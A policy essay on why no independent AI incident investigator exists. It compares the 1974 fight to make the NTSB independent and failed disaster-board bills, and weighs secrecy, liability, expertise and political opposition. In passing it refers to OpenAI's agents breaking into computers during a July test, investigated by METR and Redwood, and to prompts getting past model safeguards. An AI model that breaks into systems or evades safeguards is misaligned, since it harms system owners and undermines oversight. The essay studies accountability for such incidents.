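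Even with this evidence, Congress did not make the board independent through a separate bill. In 1973 the board opposed a separate bill for a new transportation safety agency. The following year, the Senate added independence for the board to a House bill on railroads and hazardous materials. The White House's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 15223* (1975) shows that the budget office and the Transportation Department preferred to keep the board where it was and strongly opposed giving it wider powers. The Navy objected, partly for security reasons, to the board investigating collisions between naval and private ships.

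Negotiators dropped a plan for the board to argue for safety in other agencies' proceedings. The budget office considered recommending a veto because the board would send its budget requests to Congress and the White House at the same time. The office decided that this objection was not serious enough to justify vetoing a useful bill on hazardous materials and railroads. President Ford signed the bill in January 1975, but called the budget provision "unacceptable" and said he would ask Congress to correct it.

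| | NTSB, 1974 | Disaster boards, 2020 to 2026 | AI investigator, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing public investigators | Yes, with decades of experience | Mostly agencies reviewing themselves | Safety institutes, which also test the models |
| Events behind the demand | Air crashes that killed hundreds | Storms, floods and fires that killed hundreds | Break-ins that injured nobody |
| Evidence of interference | Officials had put pressure on a public investigator | Agencies wrote their own reviews | A company set the terms of an outside inquiry |
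| Larger bill to carry the plan | One on railroads and hazardous materials, which became law | One on wildfires and drought, which passed only the House | None so far |

The biggest difference is that the reformers of 1974 already had an investigator to protect, and could show Congress that officials had interfered with an agency it had created. Supporters of an AI investigator must persuade legislators to create an agency, fund it, give it powers and make it independent, all at once. OpenAI's limits on METR's inquiry most closely resemble the FAA's request to rewrite reports, but METR is a private group, so Congress has less reason to take offense.

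The opposition in 1974 did not stop the bill, though it would look familiar today. The White House wanted control, a department did not want to lose an agency, and the military worried about secrets.

### Definitions and secrets

One common explanation is that nobody agrees on what counts as an AI incident. The Frontier Model Forum wants concrete thresholds, and Rosenzweig accepted that any threshold for hacks would be arbitrary. Bad definitions do cause trouble, as California's threshold did after the attack on Hugging Face.

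But legislators often set arbitrary thresholds. The Senate's 1974 bill required the NTSB to investigate railroad accidents that killed someone or did more than $500,000 in damage, and set the damage figure for truck and bus accidents at $75,000. Sorensen's bill covers storms and floods that kill at least 10 people or injure at least 100, along with any that the President declares a major disaster. His board would then vote within 14 days on whether to investigate. An AI law could also set a threshold, perhaps starting from the federal agencies' new definition of a control incident, and leave borderline cases to the investigator. The lack of a definition would slow the drafting of a bill, but it does not explain why so few people have tried to draft one.

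Secrecy is a more serious problem. Dixon and Frase expected companies to object on these grounds, and Anthropic's redactions in METR's October assessment suggest they were right. But METR had already seen the evidence Anthropic withheld from the public. The company was concerned about publication, and investigators can often explain a failure without publishing everything they read. The NTSB can demand design data from aircraft manufacturers, which also have secrets to protect.

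State secrets are harder, because a model that can break into other companies' computers is also useful to an intelligence agency. In 1974, the Navy hoped to work out rules with the NTSB and left the decision on the bill to the budget office. A government could similarly give its AI investigators security clearances and exclude military systems. This might satisfy the US government if the investigators were American, but it would do little to persuade it to let in inspectors from an international body.

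### Lawsuits, rivalry and expertise

Companies also have reason to fear, as Hoefer argues, that their answers to an investigator will end up in court. It is hard to tell how much this fear has kept governments from creating an investigator, because few bills have proposed one and companies have seldom had to take a public position. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published embarrassing accounts of their own failures, so the fear of lawsuits does not prevent all disclosure. Legal protection is also a known remedy. Smith would keep a disaster board's findings out of litigation, as US law does for the NTSB's, and GovAI wants governments to try safe harbors for early AI incident reports.

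The disaster boards would have investigated mainly government agencies, which usually have less to fear from a damages suit than a private company does, but the bills to create them still failed. Although liability may make companies resist an outside investigation, officials can resist one even when they have no fear of paying damages.

Rivalry between the United States and China better explains why there is no international investigator than why there are no national ones. Kratsios's objection to "global governance" at the Security Council would not apply to an American agency investigating an American company, and China would learn only what the agency published. Rivalry also does not permanently rule out international rules. The Soviet Union stayed out of ICAO until 1970, almost two decades after ICAO adopted Annex 13, and other countries used the rules in the meantime.

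Qualified people are scarce. Governments struggle to pay for experts, as Gardhouse and colleagues point out, and no existing office could supply an AI agency's first staff the way the Civil Aeronautics Board did for the NTSB. But METR and Redwood learned a great deal about OpenAI's agents with only three investigators, so a small agency could probably handle a few major incidents a year.

An AI incident investigator could borrow experts, though not necessarily from the company under investigation. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)* mentions critics who wanted the NTSB to rely less on interested parties and more on government laboratories and universities. For AI, this would help only if those institutions had people who understood the most advanced models and computers powerful enough to run them. The shortage of experts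 is therefore a good reason to start small, but it would be a better reason to do nothing if governments had tried to recruit investigators and failed.

### Whether existing authorities are enough

In 2025 the British government told Parliament that it would rely mainly on existing regulators, the clearest official version of the argument that no new body is needed. In the United States, supporters of this view can point to the federal and state inquiries into OpenAI, which have legal powers that METR lacked.

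This argument is strongest for harm that existing law already covers. If a hospital's software injures a patient, the health regulator knows the hospital and a court can award compensation. A new agency might duplicate their work and place more demands on the company. The argument is weaker for the July incident, which began in OpenAI's own tests. If prosecutors find that the company broke no law, they may have no reason to explain why its staff let the test continue.

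Regulators can also be poor judges of their own work. The FAA's request to rewrite the NTSB's report in 1970 is a clear example, and Fugate's description of FEMA's reviews suggests the problem persists.

### Opposition to an agency outside the government's control

Political opposition has been a bigger obstacle than any of the technical difficulties. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (September 2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and that the president still opposed regulation. That month, a single Republican senator's objection blocked Warner's AI safety bill. The administration had already removed all the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board.

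Governments have created many new offices for AI, including the safety institutes and the White House task force, so opposition to new offices can't be the whole reason that none has created an incident investigator. A government can redirect or dismiss the officials in these offices. But an independent investigator could publicly blame the government itself, for example for approving a dangerous model or ignoring a warning.

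The budget office's memo to President Ford shows this concern unusually clearly. Besides objecting to the direct budget requests, the office opposed an early plan to let the board's chairman serve a full term, because a new president might want someone who "would work well with his Administration." Congress settled on two-year terms. The Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* has since made it harder to protect such officials from removal. Sorensen's bill would let the President remove board members only for neglect of duty or malfeasance, but the courts might no longer enforce that limit.

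Part of the reason may be that most legislators have never had to vote on an AI investigator. There has been little organized demand for one, even from the advocacy groups that wrote to Senate leaders in September, and Torres and Luttrell's bill came so late in the session that there was almost no time for a hearing. The lack of an investigator therefore doesn't mean that politicians considered the idea and rejected it.

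### Would an investigator weaken accountability?

Some reasons to oppose an investigator have nothing to do with protecting a company or an agency. An inquiry that assigns no blame may let those at fault escape it. Nguyen and colleagues fear that investigators who concentrate on a "rogue" model will help its developer avoid responsibility. Companies could also use an inquiry as an excuse to delay answering everyone else, and politicians to wait for the final report.

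The usual reply to the objection that safety boards let powerful people off lightly is that safety investigators and prosecutors can work on the same case, using the same emails and transcripts. An investigator's report can also be very damaging even if it blames no one legally, as the report on the Washington collision was for the FAA. Fugate and Revkin expect powerful people to resist a safety board, which would be odd if such boards let them off lightly.

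Two Republican senators raised nearly the opposite concern in 1974. Norris Cotton and Glenn Beall agreed that the NTSB should be independent, but refused to endorse the committee's report, objecting that it judged officials who had no chance to defend themselves in it. The committee had replaced names with job titles, but the senators pointed out that anyone could still identify the officials.

An AI investigator would have the same difficulty with OpenAI's decision of June 27 to let its test continue. Perhaps only a few employees were on call, and their colleagues would recognize them in any detailed account. The investigator could show them the draft, publish their objections, and make clear what their managers had told them to do, but it could not guarantee that nobody would blame them. This is a reason for careful procedures and for protecting employees' statements, but the public would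 lose a lot if the investigator left the decision out of its report.

The accountability objection is strongest when victims raise it, because a broad safe harbor could leave them without evidence. A narrow safe harbor that kept transcripts available to the courts would avoid this, though companies might then be less forthcoming. Some loss of candor seems acceptable if it means victims can still sue.

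### Would published findings help attackers?

Rosenzweig warned that hackers could adapt to a safety board's recommendations. The warning may apply more strongly to AI, because a full account of how a prompt got past one model's safeguards could show attackers how to get past those of other models.

The investigator could warn developers privately and publish its report once they had fixed the problem. The report could describe the type of weakness without printing the prompt. This would not work perfectly, since some developers would be slow to fix their models and people may still be running old versions on their own computers. For a few incidents, the investigator might only be able to publish a short summary.

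But secrecy also has drawbacks, as aviation shows. Claims Journal's *Publication of Air Crash Probes Falls Short, Safety Advocates Say* (2026) reports that national agencies around the world have not published enough air accident reports to produce recommendations that could make flying safer. Most air accidents involve no attacker who could use the report, and international rules already call for a final report. If agencies still publish too little in aviation, an AI law that let officials withhold anything sensitive would probably lead them to withhold far too much.

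A better law would let the investigator, after consulting security officials, decide what to leave out of its reports, and would require it to explain long delays to the legislature, as the NTSB must. Many findings would be of little use to an attacker. For example, METR and Redwood's finding about impossible tasks lets other developers check their own tests without showing anyone how to break into a system.
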